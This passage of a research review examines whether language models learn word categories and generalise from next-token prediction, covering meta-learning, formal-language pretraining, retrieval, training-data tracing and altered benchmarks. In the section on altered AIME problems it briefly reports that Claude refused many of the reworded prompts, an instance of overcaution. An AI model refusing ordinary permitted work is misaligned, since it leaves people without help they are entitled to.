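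*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) tested whether preparing the network on 5,000 languages gives it a preference for simple ones. If it did, preparation on complicated languages should have made the network a worse learner, but varying whether simple or complicated languages came up more often made no difference. Preparation on a single language could help as much as preparation on all 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism, such as the counting needed for "abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc". A similar type of recurrent network that cannot learn to count in this way gained nothing. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the preparation builds mechanisms such as counters into the weights, although they did not look for the counters inside the networks.

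A prior should also keep restraining a learner as it sees more data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the loss does this once the preparation is over. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the prepared network on each small set of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network's predictions for new strings got worse, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

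They also tested a language in which a run of a's comes before an equally long run of b's. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 a's, the network had learned a good approximation to the language but not the rule. It could tell where a string should end only for up to 38 a's, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule and would be right at any length. The network's average loss was also above the optimum (0.306 against 0.273). Strings with more than 38 a's turn up only about once in five million draws, so this gap comes almost entirely from shorter strings.

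Formal languages of this kind do not test beliefs about categories. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, came closer by distilling a prior over concepts. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) adds a stage after distillation, in which the network trains on people's responses until its predictions of other responses stop improving. In four case studies of concept learning, this method predicted people's behaviour better than traditional approaches did. But the network is trained to predict human answers, so its success is weak evidence of what a model can learn by predicting text.

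A more direct experiment would generate the preparatory texts from Kemp's model, some with uniform categories and others with mixed ones. If both kinds of text led to the same predictions about a new category after one example, the prior would not have transferred.

### Brackets before English

A simpler way to change the starting weights is to train a model first on a formal language, with the usual objective, and then on ordinary text. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) did this with a GPT-2-sized model and limited amounts of English, Japanese and Basque. It treated the first stage as a way to control the learner's inductive bias.

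*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several first stages of training. The best used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". A billion-parameter model that started with about 30 million bracket tokens reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total as a standard model did after 1.63 billion, which is 33 per cent fewer. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of English.

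The benefit depended on the bracket language's rule. Random strings made a smaller model worse at English, and a language of exact copies, such as "123123", did not lower its loss either. Strings that imitated the bracket language's two- or three-token sequences without following its rule were less useful than the bracket language itself. After the smaller model had learned English, the researchers kept only the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. The model predicted English better with this half than with randomly chosen halves, which suggests that it had reused what it learned from brackets. Too long a first stage was harmful, and even the best first stage lowered scores on some kinds of grammar test.

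*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters when only the first 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training data was abstract. Such gains may not show up in the loss. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with 135 million parameters to track the contents of a stack, a memory from which the last item added is the first to leave. In a typical string, A and B go onto the stack, B comes off and C goes on, and the model must then list what is left, "A C". With this first stage, the model scored up to 3.9 points higher, out of 100, on questions that require several steps of reasoning, but its loss on ordinary text was about the same as without it.

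A nearly identical first stage with a queue, where A would leave first, made the model worse at these questions than no first stage. Mixing the stack strings into the ordinary text helped far less than putting them first, and adding them at the end did not help. So the early weights affected what the model later learned from billions of tokens of text, though the effect did not show in its average prediction score.

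These results are evidence against the idea that any head start would suffice. They are less informative about categories, because the gains were in grammar and in questions whose later steps depend on earlier ones. A researcher could test the account on categories by training models on Smith's MN/PQ language, with and without an earlier stage of training on brackets. If the bracket stage neither raised the probability of missing MN pairs nor delayed the later memorisation, there would be little reason to think that it helps a model form word classes.

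### Practice at learning

McCoy and Griffiths's preparation also gave the network practice at learning, because it had to learn one small language after another. Other researchers think ordinary training lacks this practice. In meta-learning, a model gets it by training on many small problems and solving each from its own examples.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this with invented instructions. Some words named colours, so "dax" might mean a red circle. Others modified the words around them, so "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" meant the circle for "lug" followed by the circle for "dax". Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions with their answers and then interpreted ten new ones. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7 per cent of the time.

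A transformer with 1.4 million parameters was trained on 100,000 problems of this kind, each with newly assigned words and rules. In each problem, it received the study examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the answer. The model from the best of ten training runs answered every question in the task given to people correctly when the researchers took its most probable response. When they sampled responses in proportion to their probabilities, 82.4 per cent were correct. Its errors resembled people's, but the researchers had deliberately included such errors in its training data, so the resemblance is not independent evidence.

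On SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands into actions, the only training example of "jump" is the word alone, and the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump around right twice". A transformer trained in the usual way got 99.27 per cent of these wrong. A transformer trained on practice problems in which the words swapped meanings got 0.22 per cent wrong. But the transformer trained on practice problems got every command wrong when the output had to be longer than any in training. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, even if the items are new.

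Their transformer learned from instructions paired with answers, so it was not a language model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to data closer to ordinary text in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, using a method called Minnow. They collected sentences that contained the same uncommon word, replaced the word with a placeholder and joined five such sentences into a sequence. For "ski", a sequence might include "Susie learned to [new-token] last winter" and "People [new-token] on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The model predicted each next token as usual. Because every word had the same placeholder, the model could not store a meaning for it and had to work out each word's meaning from the earlier sentences.

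They trained small transformers from scratch on these sequences and on ordinary sentences from the same sources. They tested a model by giving it four sentences for each of four words it had never practised and having it choose which of those words belonged in another sentence.

| Source of the text | Tokens | Words practised | Small model with Minnow | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5.8 million | 7,790 | 72% | 71% |
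| Mixed text, including children's books and Wikipedia | 7.8 million | 15,821 | 77% | 78% |

Random guessing would get 25 per cent right. The small models did about as well as Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on far more text. But many correct answers could come from matching topics alone, since a sentence about snow probably goes with other sentences about snow. Llama 3 was also at a slight disadvantage because it read the sentences with the invented word "dax" rather than a placeholder it had practised with. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of practice. That would require a small model trained on the same text without the sequences, and if it did just as well, the practice would be unnecessary.

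In Kim and Smolensky's sentences, topic gives no clue to the answer, because the example and the test sentence share only the new word's category. Llama 3 chose correctly between two new words 64 per cent of the time, where chance was 50, and 83 per cent after training with Minnow. That training changed only the embeddings of the placeholder and of the marker between sentences, so it did not create the categories. Llama 3 must already have had most of what it needed to place the words, and mainly lacked a token to signal that a word was unknown and had to be worked out from its context.

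### Variety with the same learner and loss

Another account holds that the learner and the objective are adequate, and that models take shortcuts when their training data are too uniform. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out how much variety is enough in a minimal case. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice. The token after the first trigger also follows the second, and the model has to predict it there:

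filler, trigger, X, filler, trigger, → X

In training, the two stretches of filler in a sequence always have the same length, so X is always at the midpoint. A transformer can therefore solve the task either by forming an induction head and copying the token after the earlier trigger, or by using position alone. The two methods are equally accurate on the training data, but only the first works when the stretches differ in length.

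Kawata and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, the choice depends on the ratio

R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all the values of q(ℓ)/ℓ

where q(ℓ) is the proportion of sequences whose filler stretches have length ℓ. Every length requires its own positional link: with a length of 3, the model learns to look from position 9 to position 5, and with a length of 4, from position 11 to position 6. Training on one length does nothing for the other links, whereas every sequence strengthens the induction head. R compares the strongest positional link with this shared mechanism.

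R is 1 if all stretches have length 3, 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if lengths from 10 to 15 are equally common. When R is below a threshold, the transformer learns to copy and also succeeds on sequences with unequal stretches, a type absent from training. When R is above a second threshold of similar size, the transformer fails on some of these sequences. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, because the evidence for copying is split among the triggers.

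The proof covers one large training step for each set of weights, and the transformer's input already included the preceding token at each position. When the researchers trained all the weights of an ordinary three-layer transformer together, more variety again led to copying, but the change was more gradual.

The same reasoning could apply to categories. With enough different words, what the members of a category share should outweigh the peculiarities of each word. A researcher could test this by keeping the total amount of text constant and varying the number of invented nouns from a few dozen to many thousands. If models trained on the most nouns still had no expectation about a new noun after one example, variety alone would not be enough. Cacioli's texts had only 32 kinds of object, so those results don't settle the question.

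### How varied text gives a model practice

The accounts based on practice and variety overlap more than their names suggest. Minnow keeps the objective of next-token prediction. For a sequence of sentences about a new word, the loss is

−log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2 given sentence 1) − log P(sentence 3 given sentences 1 and 2) − …

and the same sum applies to any document. Suppose that a local news story introduces a campaigner called Brannock and mentions her ten more times. The first sentence tells a model that "Brannock" is a person's name, and every later mention tests whether the model can use that information. The next story has other names, and a manual or a fantasy novel introduces words of its own. Storing the facts about Brannock is of no use for these documents. What carries over is the ability to read a first mention and predict how the word will behave from then on.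 A large and varied body of text therefore contains millions of small learning problems, although nobody designed them.

For this reason, several researchers have described in-context learning as implicit meta-learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* applies this idea to tasks like Lake and Baroni's. Networks trained on many related tasks learned to combine familiar parts in new ways from examples in the context, even when ordinary learning in the weights failed. Large language models could do the same without such training. The article suggests that predicting text may act as meta-learning at a large enough scale, because combining new ideas while reading helps a model predict some passages.

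Ordinary text gives less concentrated practice with new words than Minnow does. Most of its words recur in many documents, so a model can often rely on what it has stored about them. The new words are probably mostly names and technical nouns, with few verbs and hardly any prepositions. New categories must be rarer still, because few documents introduce two contrasting classes of words, like "lome" and "pring". A model could therefore become good at placing a new word in a known category long before it had much practice with new categories.

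The two accounts still make different predictions. A researcher could take a varied text and scatter its sentences, so that each new name appears as often as before but never twice in the same document. The scattered text would contain the same sentences but give a model no practice at learning from context. If a model trained on it could use new words as well as one trained on the original text, variety alone would be enough. Chan, Santoro and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters suggest that the model trained on scattered text would do worse, because their transformers learned from the prompt only when characters tended to recur within a sequence.

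### Looking up past experiences

Practice of this kind helps a model use information in its context, but most of what it has read is no longer there. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that models store information in a form suited to the task they were doing at the time. A model that has read "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the sentence is in its context. People can recall the original experience and use it in a new way, using a memory system that depends on the hippocampus.

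To test whether such a memory would help, the researchers trained transformers from scratch with an oracle, a retrieval system that always put at least one relevant training document into the context, usually among irrelevant ones. The objective was still next-token prediction, with no extra training on the retrieved text. In one task, the transformers were trained on invented facts about 1,000 entities and then had to reverse relations that had appeared in only one direction. In another, they had to use parts of a code that had been defined in training but never used. They scored close to zero on both tests without retrieval and did well with it. Retrieving only irrelevant documents brought little improvement, so their content mattered.

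Retrieval helped much less if the transformers had never practised using information within a document. When the researchers removed the training sequences that showed a relation in both directions, the score with retrieval fell to about 12 per cent on the first task. The score on the second task was about 6 per cent without similar sequences. The usefulness of retrieving particular experiences therefore seems to depend on the practice that varied documents can provide.

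In one of their tests, which directly involved categories, the transformers learned which larger group a new kind of thing belonged to and had to infer its other properties, as someone might infer that eagles have wings from knowing that they are birds. When similar things had similar properties throughout the training text, transformers without retrieval also generalised fairly well on such tests. When the researchers weakened these associations, both versions did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still limited advantage. Learning in the weights thus seems to capture what members of a category share, while retrieval is more useful for particular facts.

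The oracle knew which documents were relevant, so the results show what a perfect memory could contribute. A real system has to find the right document, and may need to know the category first to find it. If realistic retrieval gave no advantage over the same model without it, the account would matter little in practice. A separate memory would also be unnecessary for the reversals if a model could make them from its weights alone. Some studies have found inferences of this general kind without retrieval, but usually with low accuracy.

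### Variables for unfamiliar symbols

The case for built-in variables rests largely on an experiment with infants. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds about two minutes of three-syllable strings, such as "ga ti ga" for some infants and "ga ti ti" for others. They then played strings of entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, so they must have recognised the familiar one despite the new syllables. Marcus argued that this required variables, as in the rule "the third item is the same as the first". A network with a separate input unit for each syllable could not recognise the pattern in new syllables, because training never changes the connections from units it does not use. Cacioli's models had a related problem with new nouns.

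Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network they had first trained to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. The network could then distinguish the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal had supplied the notion of sameness. So the reply showed that a network could use that notion, but not that it could learn it by predicting the next syllable.

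Transformers complicate this dispute because their attention heads are designed to compare tokens. Yang and colleagues found roles in Llama 3, when it completed such patterns, that nobody had programmed, which counts against the claim that variables have to be built in. The finding is still compatible with the weaker claim that a learner needs something like variables, and part of the machinery for comparing symbols was built in. A stronger counterexample would be a network that learned such patterns without any built-in way of comparing symbols and without separate training on sameness.

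Lake and Baroni's experiment also tests how far people follow explicit rules. One comparison model was given the true rules of the invented language and made occasional random errors. It predicted people's responses much worse than the practised transformer. When the researchers added people's typical biases to the rule model, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, the two models predicted the responses about equally well. People's behaviour on this task therefore does not show whether they apply explicit rules. The transformer cannot produce a symbol missing from its fixed list of outputs. Lake and Baroni suggest adding a mechanism that points to a symbol in the examples and copies it, which would be a small step towards what Marcus had in mind.

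### Images and interaction

Children hear most new words while looking at things and dealing with other people, and many researchers think text alone is too poor a source to learn from. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas tested part of this idea in 2023 by training language models with and without images on datasets of different sizes. They tested the models' knowledge of syntactic categories as well as meanings. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the models had little text, and richer information from text sometimes cancelled the benefit. This is evidence against the view that a model needs images to learn word classes. Perception may still explain part of children's efficiency, since they hear far less language than a large model is trained on.

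Seeing and handling objects is not always enough to develop a shape bias. The toddlers studied by Smith and colleagues did not develop one without hearing the objects' names. A language model can learn something from text about which things share a name, but text rarely provides independent information about their shape.

Adding images does not test the role of interaction, in which a child points, makes a mistake and hears a correction. A controlled experiment would give two models the same words and images but let only one choose what to ask about. If that model was no better at extending a new name from one object to another, the advantage of interaction in ordinary life would have to come from the data it gathers rather than from the act of asking.

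## Evidence from the largest models

Researchers can rarely run controlled comparisons on the largest models. Retraining one with a few constructions removed from its training text costs too much, and the companies that build these models seldom publish that text. Even when the text is public, it can run to trillions of tokens, so it is hard to be sure a test item is new. Researchers have therefore traced models' answers back to the training text, or altered familiar tasks so that a remembered answer no longer helps.

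### Searching the training text for an answer

The simplest way to trace a model's answer to its training text is to search that text for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The system searches trillions of tokens for word-for-word matches and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies this system to moral judgements by an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. Few of the output tokens matched the training text. Of those that did, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in the judgement itself. The 1 per cent figure means little, because a judgement is probably much shorter than the reasoning behind it.

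Failing to find a model's output in its training data doesn't show that the model has generalised. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace often fails to find the source of code once someone has renamed its variables, because each new name interrupts the match. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival system at ranking the true source. Exemplar theories raise a deeper difficulty, because they imply that a learner without any stored categories would also produce text that doesn't match its training data. On Ambridge's account, speakers form new sentences by analogy with stored ones.

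Looser methods count how often related phrases occur together. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, paired phrases from questions with phrases from their answers and estimated

probability of the answer phrase = documents containing both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

If "capital of Portugal" occurs 1,000 times and 300 documents contain both it and "Lisbon", the estimate is 0.3. They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and a model's probabilities, and treated a high correlation as memorisation and a low one as generalisation.

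In the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 on one version of the measure and rose with model size. It was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems. When translating, larger models also produced more pairs of phrases that had never occurred together in a training document.

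The mathematics result is weak evidence of generalisation because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems, and a model that wrote nonsense would also have probabilities unrelated to the counts. The trivia result is easier to interpret, although a model that had learned a general pattern could also be more confident about common answers.

### Estimating which documents mattered

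Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to find indirect evidence for grammar, can connect an answer to a document that shares none of its wording. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied them to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved short sums, the slope of a line or simple equations.

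| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500, so the answers to the mathematical questions were not simply absent from the sample. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

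Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers. This is a kind of generalisation to new combinations, since such procedures treat all numbers alike. However, many of the influential documents contained similar calculations with other numbers, so an exemplar theorist could describe the result as analogy with worked examples. The sample was also a small part of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums.

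Their conclusion also depends on whether influence functions find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on smaller models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that showed a particular construction or stated a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. For items that only the first model got right, they checked whether the influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

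With the best method for each case, the removed sentences made up as much as 86 per cent of the top ten for constructions such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant too. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself", because both require a pronoun that agrees with "boy". In the work on indirect evidence, Dai and colleagues also found that direct examples were over-represented among the most influential sentences but were still a minority.

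Therefore, if an answer does not appear in the top documents, that is weak evidence that the model did not use it. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is more convincing because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. However, nobody has shown that the method is equally accurate for the two kinds of question.

The experiment also suggests that models can answer some factual questions without recalling a sentence that states the fact. One model, trained on Wikipedia, got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text supported well right. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare. A second model, trained on the remaining text, lost 261 of the facts but still got roughly 400 right. The filter probably missed some relevant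 sentences, and a model can guess some answers from related facts or from how common a name is.

### Familiar phrases and wrong steps

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's 20 most likely continuations for each token of its written reasoning and checked whether the more probable ones were also more frequent in the training text. They did this separately for the words just before the token, earlier parts of the answer and the question. For example, when the model miscounted the fruit in a list, it wrote "appearing 5", which is a common phrase.

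A version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters solved 82.0 per cent of school mathematics problems in their original form, but only 25.6 per cent after Li and colleagues changed the numbers. One change multiplied each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and added another prime, so that 15 might become 13 × 15 + 11 = 206. Other changes used decimals or binary numbers. These changes make the numbers less familiar but also make the arithmetic harder, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how much the model had relied on memory.

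Correct steps followed the training frequencies more closely than wrong steps did in the original problems, but less closely in the altered ones. Frequent phrases thus seem to help in familiar cases and mislead in unfamiliar ones. The words just before a wrong token were the strongest of the three sources in up to 67 per cent of cases. But one of the three must always be strongest, so this percentage does not show that memory caused the errors. The token with the highest memorisation score in a faulty step was wrong 31 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a token chosen at random.

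### Altered tasks and newer models

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but leaves the mathematics unchanged, so harder sums can't explain a drop in accuracy. The strongest models mostly did well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, which is not a failure to generalise. The open models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. Solving an altered problem doesn't prove that a model can generalise, because the problems date from 2024 and 2025, and a model that decoded the text might still have remembered the answer.

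Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, instead varied the language of the answer, giving five models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any obscure language was 11.2 per cent, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after receiving error messages and trying again. The prompts included full documentation for each language, and three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

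The obscure languages are much rarer than Python. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists 684,596 projects under Python and 86 under Befunge-98. But the designers of these languages also made them difficult on purpose. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Sharma and Chopra did not test human programmers, who might also fail after reading the documentation. The models they tested date from March 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones.

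GPT-5.4's errors differed between programming languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of its programs broke the rules of the language and could not run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it more often wrote a valid program that did the wrong thing. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to rarity, but by their own counts Whitespace, with 125 projects, is slightly more common than Befunge-98. They also contrast their results with an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent. Examples seem to help more when the new language is related to one the model has already learned. A researcher could separate rarity from difficulty by inventing a language as easy as Python but with different rules, and testing both models and programmers on it.

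### Working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language

The International Linguistics Olympiad comes closer to testing word categories. Contestants receive a few words or sentences in a language they probably don't know, work out its rules and apply them to new cases. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2026 problems. The jury had kept these secret, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

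Members of the jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, which was above the gold-medal cutoff of 70.0 and would have placed it fourth among the contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. An ensemble of four open models scored 20.3, even though the researchers picked the best of its four answers to each task.

The models' training data might have included information about the languages, so the researchers also tested them with the languages' names and background information removed. On the automatic scoring, which is stricter about the form of an answer, Claude's score fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6's from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 39.4 to 46.8. None of these changes was statistically reliable, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Averaged across models, scores on one of the five languages, Yélî Dnye, fell reliably,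 by 5.8 points.

This is good evidence that the strongest models can find and apply rules that they could not have memorised. But the jury noticed that the models sometimes missed broad patterns that people found. In the Komnzo problem, for example, no model identified "-a-" as a separate part of the verb in sentences about the more distant past. The models also tended to explain one task at a time, whereas people gave a single analysis of all the data. This was partly because the researchers asked for a separate explanation of each task.

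The contest tests how models learn from the prompt. Some smaller models do this by similarity, while larger ones rely more on rules. The contest does not show which categories the models had stored in their weights.

### Proofs that no training text contained

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 rule out the view that language models only repeat what they have read. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

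The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This statement about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. Nobody had proved it before, so no model could have copied a proof from its training text.

The results do not rule out more flexible exemplar theories, since a learner can reach something new by adapting and combining known arguments. It is hard to tell to what extent the work on the Riemann hypothesis did this. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

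Claude also had help. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Proof checkers can also make up for unreliable guesses. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a valid step and a checker rejects every invalid one, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one valid step. The model still has to suggest valid steps often enough, but most of its suggestions can be wrong.

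### Separating prediction from later training

Developers train the models behind these successes by reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve a problem, then a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The score can depend on a whole answer or proof, so training can reward a correct result even if no one has written the same text before. Such models also reason at length before answering, which lets them test ideas and correct mistakes. Their success therefore shows what next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and long reasoning can do together.

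Comparing a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, with its later versions can help to separate the effects of next-token prediction from those of later training. Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model before and after instruction training, with some prompts worded more like the training text than others. With the less familiar wording, the model's accuracy after instruction training rose from 3.1 to 7.9 per cent on school mathematics but fell from 29.8 to 10 per cent on trivia. Later training can therefore improve one ability and damage another, so a finished model's score is a poor guide to what prediction alone taught it. The mathematics scores are very low, though, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

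Li and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model either to answer immediately or to write out its steps first. Their results show how much the method of answering can matter when the weights stay the same.

| Task | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations with the original numbers | 33.3% | 89.8% |
| Calculations with altered numbers | 11.3% | 39.3% |
| Capitalising book titles as usual | 87.5% | 26.7% |
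| Capitalising only by an unusual rule | 47.8% | 53.1% |

Writing out the steps greatly improved the model's calculations but made it much worse at ordinary titles. Li and colleagues suggest that it could recall well-known titles whole, and that the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes. Testing a model with only one answer format, immediate or step by step, may therefore miss a procedure it can carry out in stages or something it can recall.

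On the linguistics problems, Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 26.7 with extended reasoning and 19.4 without it. Part of the gain probably came from better formatting, because the model put its answers in the required format 93 per cent of the time with reasoning and 64 per cent without. But among the small systems that teams entered in the contest, which had to finish within 30 minutes on one modest processor, prompts for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by an average of 1.55 points.

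A researcher could find out what next-token prediction contributes to word categories by taking a model with public training text and testing copies saved after each stage of training. The test would compare the probabilities each copy gives to permitted and forbidden word combinations, using permitted combinations that never occurred in the training text. Because the model writes no answer, neither extended reasoning nor practice at following instructions could explain success. If the base model already preferred the permitted combinations, later training could not be the source of that ability. If the preference appeared only after reinforcement learning, the success of today's strongest models would be weak evidence of what prediction alone can teach.
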